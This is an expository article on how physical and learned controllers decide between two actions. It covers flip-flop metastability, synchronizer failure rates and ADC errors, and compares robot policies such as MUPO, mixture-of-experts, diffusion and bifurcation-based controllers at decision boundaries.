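Parking and circling both satisfy the safety condition in the theorems of Zou and colleagues, but they break the condition that every start must lead to the goal by time T. The infeasibility theorem therefore shows only that a continuous policy must, from some start, either cause a collision or miss the deadline. If a warehouse robot can brake, its designer can choose the late arrival. With a continuous controller, the robot then slows down near the saddle behind a pillar and may take a long time to get round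 the pillar. Designers don't have this option for an aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air, or for the thruster in the disk, which cannot switch off.

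## Decision times measured in circuits, and where a digital controller decides

A digital computer makes billions of yes-or-no decisions a second, almost always on time. Lamport proved that a mechanism with a continuous range of inputs cannot always decide by a deadline, but his proof doesn't apply to most of these decisions, because they start from voltages that already clearly represent 0 or 1. It does apply when a computer reads a signal from outside, because the signal may be changing during the reading. Engineers have measured how long circuits take to decide in this situation and how rare the slow decisions are.

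### How engineers found the problem

A *flip-flop* is a circuit that stores one bit. It has two stable states, whose output voltages represent 0 and 1. Most computers run on a clock, a steady train of pulses, and a flip-flop stores a new value at each pulse. If the value is changing as the pulse arrives, the flip-flop can linger in a balance between its stable states, a condition called *metastability*.

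In *Metastability Lecture*, a 1992 talk, Charles Molnar recalled meeting the problem in 1963 while designing the LINC, a laboratory computer for biologists. One of its instructions checked an outside signal and skipped the next instruction if the signal was on. In the first design, the signal went directly to every flip-flop in the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. Counting from 01111 to 10000 requires all five flip-flops to switch. If the signal changed at the wrong moment, only some of them switched, and the computer went to an unintended address.

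The designers then added a *synchronizer*, a single flip-flop that reads the outside signal and passes one value to all the others. The computer still lost control occasionally, because the synchronizer sometimes had not settled to a clear value by the next clock pulse.

Few people believed this. Molnar recalled that circuit engineers found it obvious and unimportant, while system designers thought it impossible because flip-flops hold only zeros and ones. One reviewer rejected a paper, arguing that any expert would know of such an important problem, and added, "I'm an expert and I don't know about it". Lamport repeats an unverified story that General Electric fired an engineer for publishing a note on the subject. Some designers had understood the problem in the 1950s, according to Lamport's comments on the paper with Palais, but the field had forgotten it.

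*The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem* (1974), from Molnar's laboratory, the Computer Systems Laboratory at Washington University, gives a fuller account. The laboratory's engineers spent 1966 trying to eliminate the problem with more complex circuits, but each new circuit only moved the indecision elsewhere. They called this game "musical glitch." Opinion began to change in December 1971, when they showed other researchers photographs of malfunctioning flip-flops. At a workshop in April 1972, participants heard evidence of failures in several commercial computers, including the PDP-10, and in the machines that routed messages on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

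### What the measurements showed

Chaney and Molnar (1973), in *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits*, published oscilloscope photographs of the effect. When they switched off the clock input of one fast flip-flop just as its data input was changing, its output hovered at a voltage between 0 and 1 before moving to one of them. A flip-flop of another type swung between 0 and 1 several times before settling. A third, often used as a synchronizer, sometimes switched cleanly but late, and sometimes produced pulses of varying width. Chaney and Molnar concluded that no fixed waiting time guarantees a settled output. They knew of no commercial flip-flop whose specifications would let a designer calculate how often it would fail.

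The photographs showed that flip-flops can hang, but not how often. For the 1974 report, the Computer Systems Laboratory adjusted the timing of two input signals to within about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the window that produced long delays. Counters then recorded how long each output stayed undecided. The results fitted the formula

P = e^(−(t − D)/T),

where P is the probability that the output is still undecided t nanoseconds after the clock pulse. D is an initial delay, and T sets how quickly the probability then falls. One type of flip-flop had D = 16 and T = 2.1 nanoseconds, and the other had D = 21 and T = 1.8. For the first type, every further 4.8 nanoseconds of waiting made indecision ten times rarer. The measurements followed this pattern down to a probability of about one in 100 million.

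Certain flip-flops built from a faster family of gates did not follow it. They stayed undecided for whole seconds, and the laboratory advised against using that family in synchronizers.

### Why the probability falls exponentially

The core of a flip-flop is a *latch*, a loop of two inverters. An inverter turns a high voltage into a low one and the reverse, so the loop is stable when one of its two voltages is high and the other is low. It also has a balance point with both voltages about halfway. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, treats the inverters near this point as simple amplifiers. Let V_A and V_B be the two voltages, measured from the balance point. Each inverter multiplies its input by −G and charges a capacitance C through a resistance R:

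RC dV_A/dt = −G V_B − V_A

RC dV_B/dt = −G V_A − V_B

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the difference V = V_A − V_B:

RC dV/dt = (G − 1)V

If G is greater than 1, the difference grows exponentially from its starting value V₀:

V(t) = V₀ e^(t/τ), with τ = RC/(G − 1).

The time constant τ is the time the difference takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The car in the earlier model moves away from the centre of the tree in the same way, with L in place of 1/τ.

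The latch has decided once the difference reaches some voltage V₁, which takes τ ln(V₁/|V₀|). This time is finite unless the difference starts at exactly zero. Suppose V₁ is 0.1 volts and τ is 20 picoseconds. A starting difference of one millionth of a volt takes 0.23 nanoseconds to grow to V₁, and a difference 100,000 times smaller takes 0.46 nanoseconds.

The latch is still undecided at time t if V₀ was within V₁e^(−t/τ) of zero. If V₀ is equally likely to be anywhere between −V₁ and V₁, this has probability e^(−t/τ). The assumption of a uniform distribution matters little for long delays, because they come only from values of V₀ very close to zero, and most distributions are nearly flat over such a narrow range.

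The derivation leaves out electrical noise. The 1974 report describes one analysis in which a realistic amount of noise made almost no difference to the result, and another in which noise had a large effect under some conditions.

### How often a synchronizer fails

A synchronizer fails if it becomes metastable and is still undecided when the next circuit reads it. Ginosar gives the standard formula:

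mean time between failures = e^(S/τ) / (T_w × f_c × f_d)

- S is the time the flip-flop has to settle before the next circuit reads it.
- τ is the time constant of its latch.
- T_w is the width of the window around each clock pulse in which a change of input can make the flip-flop metastable.
- f_c is the number of clock pulses per second.
- f_d is the number of times the input changes per second.

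Suppose τ and T_w are both 20 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 gigahertz (a billion pulses per second), and the input changes 100 million times per second. The windows cover T_w × f_c = 2% of the time, so the flip-flop becomes metastable two million times per second. Whether this matters depends on S.

| Time to settle, S | e^(S/τ) | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 ns | 2.7 × 10^5 | 0.13 seconds |
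| 0.5 ns | 7.2 × 10^10 | 10 hours |
| 0.75 ns | 1.9 × 10^16 | about 300 years |
| 1 ns | 5.2 × 10^21 | 82 million years |

At this clock speed, one nanosecond is a single clock cycle. Designers usually add this wait with a second flip-flop that samples the first flip-flop's output one cycle later. If the input changes too close to a clock edge, the change may appear at the second flip-flop's output after one cycle or two, but that output is almost always a clear 0 or 1. A well-designed system works with either delay.

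A designer must still send each outside signal through only one synchronizer. Two in parallel may produce different values, as the flip-flops in the LINC's program counter did. Ginosar tells of a spacecraft in which such a mismatch turned on too many units at once and burned out the power supply during testing.

The exponential also makes the result very sensitive to τ. If τ doubles to 40 picoseconds in the example, the mean time between failures for a one-nanosecond wait drops from 82 million years to 10 hours. Ginosar warns that low supply voltage or extreme temperature can raise τ by several orders of magnitude. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) notes that τ and T_w also vary between chips, so advanced models give a range for the failure time instead of one number.

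The failure rate also grows in proportion to the number of synchronizers, so a chip with 1,000 of them fails 1,000 times as often as a chip with one. If a million cars each carried 1,000 of the synchronizers in the last row of the table, one synchronizer among them all would fail about once a month.

Nobody has measured failure times of millions of years. The prediction for a wait of 50τ, in the last row, assumes that the exponential law holds over almost 22 orders of magnitude, whereas the 1974 measurements covered eight. *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (2026) explains that its tests did not explore deep metastability because the events would be too rare to observe in a reasonable time and hard to tell apart from noise. The physics of the latch gives good reason to trust the law, but the flip-flops that hung for seconds show that the law depends on the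 circuit behaving like the simple model.

A computer can avoid these failures altogether by waiting until the decision is complete. Kinniment (2009) describes an arbiter with a filter that blocks the output until its latch has settled, so its response time has no upper limit. The Washington University laboratory built arbiters on the same principle, which required both competing processors to stop during the decision. A controller with a deadline cannot wait indefinitely, so it has to accept some probability of failure.

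*Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) instead studies what circuits can compute correctly while some of their bits are still undecided. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 whenever either input is 1, so a clear 1 on one input makes an undecided bit on the other irrelevant. Such circuits can postpone a decision or make it unnecessary, but in the paper's model they cannot resolve or detect metastability with certainty.

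### One reading through a digital controller

Suppose a sensor measures the car's offset from the tree and produces a voltage between 0 and 1 volt. One metre to the left gives 0 volts, the centre gives 0.5 volts, and one metre to the right gives 1 volt. The voltage varies continuously with the offset, so the controller has not yet chosen a side.

An *analogue-to-digital converter* turns the voltage into a whole number. With 12 bits there are 4,096 possible numbers, each covering about half a millimetre of offset. One common type finds the number by repeated halving. It uses a latch to compare the voltage with 0.5 volts, then with 0.25 or 0.75 volts depending on the result, and continues until it has made 12 comparisons.

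If the car is almost exactly in the centre, the first comparison is very close and the other 11 are easier. *Metastability in SAR ADCs* (Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) explains that a properly designed converter of this type faces only one such close comparison per reading. In the paper's simplified model, the probability that it remains unresolved is 2^N e^(−T/τ), where N is the number of bits and T is the time available for the comparison. With 12 bits, τ = 20 picoseconds and T = 1 nanosecond, the probability is about 8 × 10^−19. A controller that takes ten readings per second would leave a comparison unresolved about once every four billion years.

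#### When a converter fails to decide

An unresolved comparison can cause a large error because different parts of the converter may read the same in-between voltage differently. Kester (2008), in *Find Those Elusive ADC Sparkle Codes and Metastable States*, gives the example of a three-bit converter of another type with an input on the boundary between 3 (binary 011) and 4 (binary 100). Either answer would be acceptable, but an undecided comparator can also produce 0 (000) or 7 (111). In early video converters, such errors appeared as white dots on the screen.

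An error like this might be harmless for the car in front of the tree, since a car in the centre can go either way, but it could cause harm in the yellow-light example. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and 50 metres from the junction has to stop. If its distance sensor covers 0 to 100 metres, an error of half the range could produce a reading near zero. A controller that committed to "go" on that single reading would leave the car inside the junction when the light turned red.

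Measured error rates depend heavily on speed. Kester reports that one eight-bit converter, taking 75 million readings per second, made about one large error per hour. At the same error rate per reading, a controller that takes ten readings per second would encounter one roughly every 860 years. A slower converter can also allow more time for each comparison, which makes errors rarer still.

Designers can limit the size of errors with a code in which neighbouring numbers differ by one bit, so that one undecided comparison shifts the result by only one step. They can also add logic that detects a missing decision and corrects the reading later. Analog Devices' *Demystifying the Conversion Error Rate of High Speed ADCs* (2014) describes a converter of this kind with a measured error rate below one in 10^15 readings. Confirming a rate of one in 10^18 would take about 95 years at a billion readings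 per second, so specifications that low must come from simulation.

#### From number to action

Once the converter has finished, the network receives one of 4,096 numbers. A register stores each bit as a voltage in one of two separate ranges. Lamport explains that the computer never examines the register while a bit is changing, so the circuits that follow do not receive an in-between voltage. Because the 4,096 numbers do not form a connected set, continuity no longer prevents a rule from giving "left" for one number and "right" for the next.

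The network then performs a fixed list of multiplications and additions. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, timed small networks that balance a pole on a cart or fly a four-rotor drone. On a simple 128-megahertz microcontroller, the average time ranged from 10 to 259 microseconds, depending on the size of the network. The slowest network used about 2.6% of a 10-millisecond control period. Across 1,000 runs of each network, the standard deviation was less than 24 nanoseconds, or about three clock cycles. Cao and colleagues attribute this steadiness to the networks' fixed size and to code that follows the same path whatever the data. These measurements of typical times don't prove a worst case, but they give no sign that some inputs take much longer than others.

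These networks output forces and thrusts, so choosing between left and right would also require an argmax, which adds little time. To compare two scores stored as 32-bit whole numbers, a processor can start from the most significant bit and stop at the first difference. If all 32 bits match, the scores are equal, and a fixed rule such as "ties go right" determines the action. The comparison therefore takes at most 32 steps, even for a tie.

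The actuator receives a clear command, but it may have its own clock. If so, the command has to pass through a synchronizer, which may deliver it one cycle later than usual. Sensors and processors with separate clocks also need synchronizers. After the command arrives, the steering moves continuously and takes a fraction of a second to reach the new angle.

#### Where the physical choice happens

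Suppose the network returns "left" for every number up to 2,047 and "right" from 2,048 upwards. For a car near the centre, the converter's comparison with 0.5 volts determines the side before the argmax runs. If training had put the decision boundary between 1,500 and 1,501, a different comparison in the converter would determine it. The network therefore sets which comparison matters, but the decision physically happens in the converter's latch. With a camera, the decision is spread over many conversions, because a one-step change in any of thousands of pixels may change which score is highest.

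Conversion allows the steering angle to jump between neighbouring inputs but does not make it jump. If the network outputs 0.5 radians per metre of offset, neighbouring numbers give angles only about 0.00024 radians apart. A car near the centre therefore steers almost straight at the tree, even though every stage of the controller is digital and finishes on time.

A digital controller with an argmax can therefore produce a definite action by a fixed deadline on every cycle, except when the converter or synchronizers fail, which good design can make extremely rare. The proof still applies to the whole device, from voltage to action, but the undecided set can be far too small to matter. The car has much less time relative to its speed of response. In the model with L = 2 per second, two seconds is only four time constants, compared with 100 billion for a latch with τ = 20 picoseconds.

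The controller outputs a definite action on each cycle, but this does not commit the car to one side, because the next reading may fall on the other side of the boundary.

### Analogue and neuromorphic controllers

An analogue controller computes with continuous voltages or currents, so the network itself may remain between two actions for some time. *Neuromorphic* hardware, which imitates networks of biological neurons, often works this way. A common circuit for choosing between options is the *winner-take-all* circuit, in which each neuron strengthens its own activity and suppresses that of the others. When two neurons are almost equally active, the difference between their activities grows as e^(t/τ), as in a latch.

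But the time constant may be far longer. Suppose it is 10 milliseconds and the controller has 100 milliseconds to choose. That allows ten time constants, so if the starting differences are evenly spread, about one choice in 22,000 is still incomplete at the deadline. At ten choices per second, this would happen about every 37 minutes. A latch with τ = 20 picoseconds reaches the same probability after 0.2 nanoseconds.

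Circuits that communicate through *spikes*, brief pulses like those of biological neurons, have a second source of delay. The strength of a signal is the rate of its spikes. If the spikes arrive at random, a circuit must wait for enough of them to tell two similar rates apart, and a faster latch would not shorten this wait. *Spike-Based Winner-Take-All Computation* (2019) gives a lower limit on the decision time for a given probability of error, and the limit is smaller when the input rates are more varied. For example, suppose two neurons fire independently and at random. A circuit that counts spikes needs about 0.16 seconds to identify the faster neuron with 95% confidence if the rates are 50 and 100 spikes per second, but about four and a half minutes if they are 50 and 51.

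A network simulated on a digital processor can also be slow to decide. *From Vision to Decision* (Wang, Sebastián and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone controller that runs on a small digital computer. Its simulated neurons delay commitment until the drone reaches a critical position, and the same equations would suit a future analogue chip. Each update of such a simulation can finish on time while the simulated activity stays near balance for many updates, so the designer has to check two time limits, one for the processor and one for the simulated network.

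## Experiments with learned controllers near a choice between two actions

Researchers have tested how learned controllers behave near a choice between two actions, using simulated cars and quadcopters and occasionally real robots. Most of these experiments compare a network that outputs one continuous action with a design that can represent several.

### Two driving tasks

Zou and colleagues trained controllers by reinforcement learning on two simulated driving tasks. In "Bypass", a stationary obstacle blocks the line the car should follow, so the car must go round it and return to the line. In "Encounter", another vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed. The car has to stay on its line, so it can avoid a collision only by speeding up to pass in front or slowing down to give way. Lamport's driver at the railway crossing faces a similar choice.

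Two of the controllers were trained with standard algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DSAC, a version of SAC that learns the distribution of future rewards instead of only the average. In both, the action is a continuous function of the car's state. The third controller uses the paper's own method, MUPO, which applies the more probable of two candidate actions, so its action can jump from one to the other.

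Training with the usual objective tends to converge on one good action, so a network with two candidates may not learn two different manoeuvres. MUPO adds a penalty for missing good actions and reduces the penalty's weight to zero during training. It also limits the network's Lipschitz constant, so that the jump comes from the choice between candidates and not from one very steep candidate.

In the usual evaluation from random starts, MUPO and DSAC earned similar rewards, SAC earned less, and the controllers appeared safe. Zou and colleagues then plotted the first action against the starting position. In Bypass, every controller steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right side. Near the middle, SAC and DSAC changed gradually from left to right and so steered straight ahead, while MUPO switched abruptly. The pattern was the same in Encounter, with acceleration and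 braking in place of left and right.

In the last experiment, the simulated car started one centimetre left of the centre, exactly at the centre, or one centimetre right of it. MUPO switched sides within this range and avoided the obstacle. DSAC's steering changed only gradually, and the car violated the safety constraint.

With enough room and time, a continuous controller could have avoided crashing in Bypass by always passing on the same side. SAC and DSAC instead learned the better manoeuvre for most starts. They crashed from a narrow band of starts between those where they passed on one side and those where they passed on the other.

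### Why random starts missed the fault

Zou and colleagues explain that the dangerous starts differ by less than a centimetre and make up a tiny fraction of all starts. Suppose the dangerous band is one centimetre wide and the starts are spread evenly over two metres. Each random start has a 0.5% chance of landing in the band, and there is a 61% chance that 100 random starts all miss it. In that case, the largest recorded constraint violation will be zero. The average reward is even less informative, since one crash in 200 runs barely changes it.

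The rarity of crashes probably also weakens training. A controller that crashes from one start in 200 seldom receives the penalty for crashing, so the penalty does little to make it give up the better manoeuvre on one side of the road.

If the car passes on the left from one start and on the right from another, the action must change somewhere between them, and a tester can find the band quickly by trying the midpoint, keeping the half where the side changes, and repeating. Twenty runs narrow a two-metre range to about two micrometres, unless the car crashes first and reveals the fault. This method needs a simulator that can repeat a start exactly, because a real robot's starting position varies by far more than two micrometres.

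Zou and colleagues also tested a Geekplus M200, a wheeled mobile robot. It followed a straight line at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle in the centre. With a continuous controller, it avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the centre. With MUPO, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried.

The number of runs is not reported. One collision shows that the failure can happen on a real robot, and it happened where the theory predicts. The evidence that MUPO is safe is weaker. Ten independent runs without a collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 such runs. MUPO also has a different training objective from SAC and DSAC, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the jump.

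### An early result with a mixture of experts

Six years earlier, Tang and Hauser (2018), in *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts*, studied the same difficulty in networks that predict a whole trajectory. They computed many optimal trajectories offline and trained networks to reproduce them from the starting state. A separate feedback controller then followed the predicted trajectory and corrected small errors.

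One task was to swing a pendulum upright. The pendulum can rotate either way, so its final angle may be 180° or −180°. A network that averages the two predicts 0°, where the pendulum hangs straight down. Tang and Hauser's alternative was a *mixture of experts*, in which a classifier selects one of several small networks. They sorted the training trajectories into groups, such as those with the same final angle, and trained one expert on each group. They tested each model from 1,000 random starts.

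| Model | Prediction error | Successful swings out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.046 | 717 |
| Three experts, grouped by final angle | 0.030 | 998 |
| The same three, then retrained jointly with softmax | 0.028 | 896 |
| Ten experts, grouped by an automatic method | 0.051 | 1,000 |

The model with the largest prediction error in this table never failed. When its classifier picks the wrong expert, the predicted trajectory may differ from the optimal one by a full turn. This counts as a large error, but the pendulum still ends upright. Joint retraining reduced the prediction error by moving predictions towards the average near the boundary, where an average fails. Tang and Hauser therefore recommend judging a controller by its success in simulated runs instead of its prediction error.

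A mixture of six experts also outperformed the single network in a task where a car had to reach a target position and heading, driving either forwards or in reverse. The mixture succeeded in 9,975 of 10,000 runs, and the single network in 6,729. For a quadcopter in empty space, where the optimal trajectory changes gradually with the starting state, both designs succeeded in all 1,000 runs.

Tang and Hauser then placed a sphere in the quadcopter's way and kept only cases where the direct route would hit it. As the starting position changed, the optimal route could switch from above the sphere to below it. In a space 20 units wide, with spheres of radius 1 to 5, the single network's trajectories went an average of 0.315 units into the sphere. The average was 0.043 with eight experts grouped by the direction in which the sphere deflected the route, and 0.167 with an automatic grouping.

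The remaining grazing collisions occur because an optimal detour often touches the surface of the sphere, so even a small prediction error can put the quadcopter inside it. Choosing the correct side does not remove this error. Tang and Hauser suggest modelling the obstacle as slightly larger than it is, or adding a separate collision-avoidance step.

Their classifier chooses once for the whole trajectory, before the system moves. MUPO chooses again at every step, and measurement noise may reverse the choice.

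### How energy-based and diffusion policies represent several actions

Robot learning also uses designs that don't need a fixed number of experts. One is the *energy-based policy*, in which a network takes an observation and a possible action and returns a number called the energy. Training lowers the energy of demonstrated actions and raises the energy of others. The controller then searches for the action with the lowest energy. Florence and colleagues proposed this for robots under the name "implicit behavioral cloning".

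A continuous energy can produce a jump in the action. For the car and the tree, let a be the steering angle in radians, x the offset in metres, and

E(x, a) = (a² − 0.25)² − 0.1xa.

At x = 0, the energy E has two equally deep valleys, at −0.5 and 0.5 radians. The last term makes the right-hand valley deeper when x is slightly positive and the left-hand valley deeper when x is slightly negative. The lowest point therefore jumps by about one radian as x crosses 0, although E changes gradually. Searching for this point serves the same role as an argmax, but over a continuous range of actions. The search takes time and may stay in the shallower valley if it starts there.

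A *diffusion policy* starts with a random action and removes the noise in several steps. A closely related method, the *flow policy*, moves a draft action y from random noise at t = 0 to a finished action at t = 1, following a velocity that the network predicts. In training, the draft is y = ta + (1 − t)z, a mix of a demonstrated action a and random noise z, and the network learns to predict the velocity a − z from y, t and the observation.

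The training uses squared error, which normally leads to averaging. It works here because the draft gradually reveals which action it contains. Suppose the demonstrators steered to −0.5 or 0.5 radians equally often for the same observation, and z has a standard normal distribution. The odds that a draft y came from a right turn are then

e^(ty/(1 − t)²) to 1.

At t = 0, left and right turns are equally likely, so the predicted velocity points towards their average, straight ahead. For a draft at 0.1 radians, the probability of a right turn is 55% at t = 0.5 and 99.99% at t = 0.9, so later steps pull the draft firmly to one side. But the finished action is still a continuous function of the starting noise, so a few draws can end between the two sides.

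### Does handling several actions explain their success?

Chi and colleagues applied diffusion to robot control in 2023. In early comparisons, researchers credited its advantage over regression to its ability to represent several actions. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the diffusion policies in these comparisons also used newer and more powerful network architectures than the regression policies.

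Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 28 standard benchmarks, using the same architectures for flow and regression policies. The two performed about equally on most tasks. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a few, which were high-precision tasks such as careful insertion.

They also checked directly whether the flow policy produced different actions from the same position. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. From a position on the block's axis of symmetry, going left is as good as going right, but every action they drew from the policy went to the same side. In another test, they replaced each random draw with the average of 64 draws, which would often have been useless if the draws had been split between left and right. Averaging reduced the success rate by only two percentage points on each of three tasks compared with starting the flow from zero noise.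 On Push-T, the rate fell from 97% to 95%.

In a third test, Pan and colleagues removed the variation from the demonstrations by collecting new ones from a deterministic policy, then trained both kinds of policy on them. Flow still did better (72% to 64%), but its lead was smaller than with the human demonstrations (78% to 58%). Flow can therefore have an advantage without several actions per observation, though variation in the human demonstrations may explain part of its lead when trained on them.

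Pan and colleagues attribute most of the flow policies' advantage to computing the action in stages and adding noise during training. A policy with only two stages and no randomness after training essentially matched the flow policies.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, also found that standard simulated benchmarks contain few observations with clearly separate valid actions, and that regression remained competitive on them. They therefore built navigation tasks with known alternatives and a robot task with two valid manoeuvres, where it matters whether a controller can represent more than one valid action.

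Some of the policies that Datres and colleagues studied store the choice in a hidden random variable. Such a policy can reproduce two equally likely manoeuvres without error only if this variable carries at least one bit of information about which one the demonstrator chose. Training usually penalises such information, and Datres and colleagues prove that the amount retained is at most a constant divided by the weight of the penalty. If the weight is too large, the policy can no longer distinguish the manoeuvres. For diffusion and flow policies, the limit comes instead from the steepness of the map from noise to action.

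These benchmark results are consistent with the crashes in Bypass. Both studies test whether one observation has several valid actions. A demonstrator who always goes left from the left and right from the right gives only one action for each observation, but the correct action still jumps between left and right. Success rates over a benchmark's ordinary starts can also hide a narrow band of failures, as success rates over random starts did in Bypass.

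A policy that can represent both actions may still fail to commit to one. In driving experiments without a prescribed route, *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy could express conflicting left and right decisions but could also behave inconsistently in complex city streets. The proposed remedy adds a second output during training that predicts a single action by regression, but the policy remains stochastic in use.

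### Imitation when the expert is smooth

Complex policies may help even if the expert has only one action for each state and that action varies smoothly with the state. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove this for a family of tasks in which an imitator has recordings of the expert but cannot practise or ask for more recordings, and does not know how the system responds to its actions. The tasks look easy because disturbances die away exponentially, both without any control and under the expert's control.

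The construction is built around two systems, each with two state variables and its own expert. The two system-expert pairs behave identically whenever the first state variable is zero. The relevant recordings contain only that case, so the imitator cannot determine which system it is controlling.

To copy the expert, the imitator must cancel the effect of the second variable on the first. In one of the systems, that effect had kept the first variable stable. Whether an error in the first variable grows then depends on the imitator's response to it, which near zero is approximately a multiple k of the error. For one choice of the construction's parameter, each step multiplies the error by 1.5 + k in one system and by −0.875 + k in the other. No single k keeps both factors between −1 and 1. The best compromise, k = −0.3125, gives factors of 1.1875 and −1.1875, so an error in either system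 grows about 240-fold in 32 steps.

The first error comes from a separate region where half of the runs begin. There the expert's action is a complicated function that the imitator can only approximate, and a mistake pushes the first variable away from zero.

The theorem covers smooth imitators that are deterministic or add noise that does not depend on the state. If the achievable error on the expert's own states is about ε, every such imitator has an error of at least a constant times 1.05^H × ε on some task in the family, where H is the number of steps. 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The bound stops growing at a ceiling, which is lower for imitators that are allowed to be steeper or more sharply curved.

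Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the ways out with a single variable x. At each step, the system multiplies x by either ρ or −ρ, where ρ is greater than 1 and the sign is fixed but unknown, and then adds the action. An action of −ρx or ρx brings x to zero, depending on the sign, and the wrong one multiplies the size of x by 2ρ. Three policies exploit this:

- A policy with a clock alternates between the two actions, so one of the first two steps brings x to zero.
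- A random policy tosses a coin at each step. The chance that x is still not zero halves every time, but in those rare runs x becomes very large.
- A policy that jumps divides the possible sizes of x into bands and alternates the action from band to band. After at most two wrong actions, x has grown into the next band, where the policy tries the other one.

A broad class of smooth random policies, including most mixtures, still loses accuracy on the original tasks, though possibly much less. If the system is unstable without control and has enough state variables, every imitator's error grows exponentially on at least one task. But ordinary smooth imitation works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states.

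In simulations of the difficult system, the error of a regression policy grew rapidly over each run. This error also increased during training, even as the prediction error on the expert's states fell. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it executed four or eight actions in a row before reading the state again. Random actions eventually did better than all the learned policies, since the system is stable when left alone.

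Unlike the crash in Bypass, this failure comes from not knowing the system, and it occurs even though the expert's action never jumps. It may explain why diffusion policies succeed on tasks with only one good action, which is consistent with the benchmark results of Pan and colleagues, who include Simchowitz and Pfrommer. However, the proof uses specially constructed systems, so it does not show how often ordinary robot tasks have this property.

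### A controller that delays its choice

The drone controller of Wang and colleagues represents a choice as a state that develops over time. Each group of simulated neurons stands for a direction, and the drone flies in the average of these directions, weighted by the groups' activity. With two targets, the activities n₁ and n₂ always add up to 1. They follow the equation

dn/dt = −n + S(PᵀPn),

with a correction that keeps the sum at 1. The columns of P are the directions of the targets, so the entries of PᵀP are the cosines of the angles between them. S is an S-shaped curve that limits the activity.

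Groups with similar directions support each other. When the drone is far away, the targets appear close together, both groups stay active, and the drone flies between them. As it approaches, the angle θ between the targets widens and the mutual support weakens. Let x = n₁ − n₂ be the lead of the first target. Near balance, x changes at a rate of approximately

β₁(μ − μ*)x + β₃C,

where μ = 1 − cos θ, C is the relative difference in the targets' apparent size, and β₁ and β₃ are positive constants. Below the critical value μ*, a small lead shrinks. Above it, the lead grows, like the voltage difference in a latch, until the drone turns towards one target. This change from one stable state to a choice between two is a *bifurcation*.

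If C and x are both exactly zero, x stays at zero forever. The tie breaks because a real image always contains some noise or a slight difference between the targets, and the growth of x amplifies it. If one target looks larger, C favours it.

Wang and colleagues tested the equations in simulation with three layouts of targets and a little noise in the drone's position. Two layouts were symmetric, with the drone starting equally far from two targets in one and from three in the other. The third was uneven, with two equally distant targets and another, farther away, near one of them. A controller that added up the pulls of all the targets and a planner that minimised the sum of the squared distances both got stuck between targets in the two-target and uneven layouts. The neural controller always reached a target. In the symmetric layouts it chose each target about equally often, and in the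 uneven layout it always flew towards the side with two targets.

A policy trained with reinforcement learning also reached a target every time, but it broke ties according to the order of the targets in its input. Shuffling the order during training reduced this bias but did not remove it. The bias helps the drone decide in a symmetric layout, but it can also send it to a target that is farther away.

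For two targets, each update of the neural controller took 0.09 milliseconds to compute, compared with 0.57 for the learned policy and 245.5 for the planner that succeeded. These times do not measure how long the drone stayed undecided. In one simulated run with visual input, the drone started near the critical position with two identical targets, and the activity moved sharply to one side after about 2.7 seconds.

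Wang and colleagues then flew a real quadrotor towards two symmetrically placed targets ten times. It stayed undecided for roughly the last 0.8 metres before turning left or right, and it turned at about the same point each time. Changes in battery voltage and balance disturbed the flights but did not prevent a choice. Ten flights are too few to estimate a small failure rate, and this test was also less demanding than Bypass because the space between the targets was empty.

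### Which tests examined the boundary and the time to decide

| Work | Tests placed at or near a tie | Measurement of decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Yes: starts at −1, 0 and 1 cm, and a robot started in the centre | None |
| Tang and Hauser | Selected examples; success rates come from sampled problems | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Actions drawn at symmetric positions; success rates come from standard benchmarks | None |
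| Simchowitz and colleagues | No boundary between two actions; the task exposes a different weakness | None; they measured error at each step |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes: symmetric layouts in simulation and flight | One simulated run, and the position of the turn in flight |

Controllers that explicitly choose one action did best in experiments that deliberately tested the boundary between two actions, but those experiments were small and used different tasks. Nobody has compared mixture, energy-based, diffusion and bifurcating controllers from the same starting states where the two actions were nearly tied.

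Such a comparison could also measure decision time. A tester could start each controller 10 centimetres, 1 centimetre and 1 millimetre from the boundary, and record when it settles on a side for the rest of the run. In the simple car model with L = 2 per second, each tenfold reduction in distance adds 1.15 seconds to the decision time. If a controller makes one choice and stores it, its decision time should not increase this way, apart from rare delays in its circuits.

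## Measurement noise at a switching boundary

A controller that uses an argmax outputs either "left" or "right" on every cycle, but a small error in the measured position can reverse its output on the next one. Suppose the car approaching the tree moves sideways at 1 metre per second in either direction. Every 100 milliseconds, the controller steers right if the measured offset from the centre is above zero and left otherwise. The car is 5 centimetres to the right of the centre, but the sensor reads 6 centimetres too low, so the controller steers left. A cycle later the car is 5 centimetres to the left, the sensor reads 6 centimetres too high, and the controller steers right. If the errors keep alternating, the car moves back and forth between these two positions until it hits the tree.

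To hold the car this way, the errors only have to exceed half the distance it moves sideways in one cycle. If the controller runs every millisecond instead, errors just over half a millimetre are enough. If the controller reacted instantly, arbitrarily small errors would be enough.

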